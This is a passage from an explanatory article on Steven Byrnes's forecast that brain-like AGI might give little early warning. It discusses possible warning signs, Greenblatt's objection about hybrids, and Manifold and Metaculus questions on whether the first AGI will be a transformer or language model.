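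*Foom & Doom 1* gives several reasons to expect no customers in between. If training is cheap, developers don't need revenue to pay for more chips. Engineers would do better to improve the current version than to prepare it for sale, since large improvements would still be easy to find. Developers might also hold it back because of safety concerns, or because they thought a brain-like system could be conscious. Byrnes allows for some profitable early use in robotics, so robot sales wouldn't contradict his forecast.

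In Byrnes's scenario, paying customers would come too late to be a warning. The share of training computation wouldn't be a useful sign either, because he expects researchers to use something like ten H100 chips, which a large company could assign to a project without outsiders noticing. Progress in language models might or might not slow first, since his brain-like system doesn't depend on a slowdown.

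Tests of learning speed might still detect brain-like AGI early. Byrnes imagines asking a superintelligence about cryptocurrency when nothing in its training mentioned the subject. It might know nothing that day and be better than any human expert the next. A test that measured improvement over a day would detect this ability, which an exam on the first day would miss. A small, early version might know very little but learn several unrelated tasks from unusually little experience. If independent researchers reproduced that result from published code, it would be the best early sign available.

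Treating exciting results on toy problems as a warning sign would cause many false alarms. If 100 small research programs produced such results for every one that led to AGI, only about 1% of the alarms would be correct. Outsiders could also see the results only if the researchers published them. Byrnes expects much of the work to be public, but a company that made the crucial discovery would have good reason to stop publishing.

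Greenblatt's objection, if he is right, makes a warning more likely. In his reply to Byrnes, he argues that developers could combine an early brain-like system with language models, or train it to imitate far more human data than any person sees. The human brain doesn't learn this way, but an unfinished copy of its algorithm might perform better with such training, and developers would want the earlier returns. If the two methods combine easily, the first sign would probably be a hybrid that beats ordinary language models at a few things. Byrnes thinks that imitation would only give the system abilities that language models already have, but nobody can test this without the algorithm.

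A theory that predicts few early signs is hard to test by waiting. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that brain-like AGI will arrive between the start of 2030 and the start of 2050, with every year equally likely and one year of warning. If they have seen no sign by the start of 2035, they can rule out the first six of those 20 years. Their estimate should fall to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%

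So eight more years of silence would take only nine points off the forecast.

The other half of Byrnes's theory, that language models will never reach AGI, is much easier to test. A language model that ran a company or learned an invented profession would refute most of it, even without progress on the cortex. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that we would probably find out "quite soon". If language models kept failing such tests despite much more training, his theory would gain support, but so would Sutton's and LeCun's. He concludes that people doing safety work have to prepare while the next approach still seems irrelevant, because any sign they waited for might leave too little time.

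### What forecasters have bet on

Public forecasts could combine all these signs into one number, but few forecasting questions match the dispute. The closest is *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* on Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money. A system counts as a transformer if attention layers hold more than half the weights in the layers that combine information from different parts of the input. If that is unclear, the developers' description settles it. If several models work together, the test applies to the one that does most of the reasoning and planning. The market pays nobody if there is no AGI by 2049.

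Another Manifold question, *Will tweaking current Large Language Models lead us to AGI?*, instead requires decisions and problem solving to go through the language model. Its creator allows extra memory, image models and programs that check the output. A system like AlphaGo that used a language model only to produce text would not count.

Other forecasting questions are less helpful. Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* is about whether language models can reach AGI, not whether they will get there first, and one trader complained that it could effectively never resolve to "no". Manifold's *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?* would use a poll to decide what counts as a language model. Matthew Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, is too broad because LeCun's and Sutton's approaches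 would count as deep learning, as would language models.

Two forecasting questions that resolve in January 2027 cover the narrower claim that transformers will still lead on most language benchmarks. Metaculus opened one in May 2024. The other, Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, is based on a bet between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush.

| Question | Estimate of "yes" | Date of estimate |
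|---|---|---|
| First AGI is a transformer (Manifold) | 51%, then 44% | February 1 and 23, 2026 |
| Tweaked language models reach AGI (Manifold) | 19% | May 2026 |
| Language models can reach AGI (Manifold) | 60% | February 2025 |
| First superintelligence is a language model (Manifold) | 41% | July 2025 |
| First AGI uses deep learning (Barnett) | 95% | October 2024 |
| Transformers lead on language in January 2027 (Metaculus) | 98% | October 2025 |
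| Transformers lead on language in January 2027 (Manifold) | 64% | April 2026 |

These estimates all predate GPT-6 Astra and the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so they are a poor guide to what forecasters think now. They are also noisy. In the last two rows, forecasters gave almost the same claim 98% on one site and, six months later, 64% on the other. Some of the gap may come from uncertainty about how hybrids would be counted, since a trader on Manifold asked how the question would treat Jamba, which mixes transformer and state-space layers.

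A hybrid AGI could also make the longer-term questions resolve in conflicting ways. Suppose its language model reads and writes, while a separate planner makes the decisions using a world model it learned from its own experience. If the planner were also a transformer, people who bet that the first AGI would be a transformer would win, even though Sutton had been mostly right about how it would learn. The question about tweaking language models would resolve to "no". If the first AGI were instead a language model built mainly from state-space layers, the transformer question would resolve to "no" even if nearly all its abilities came from human text.
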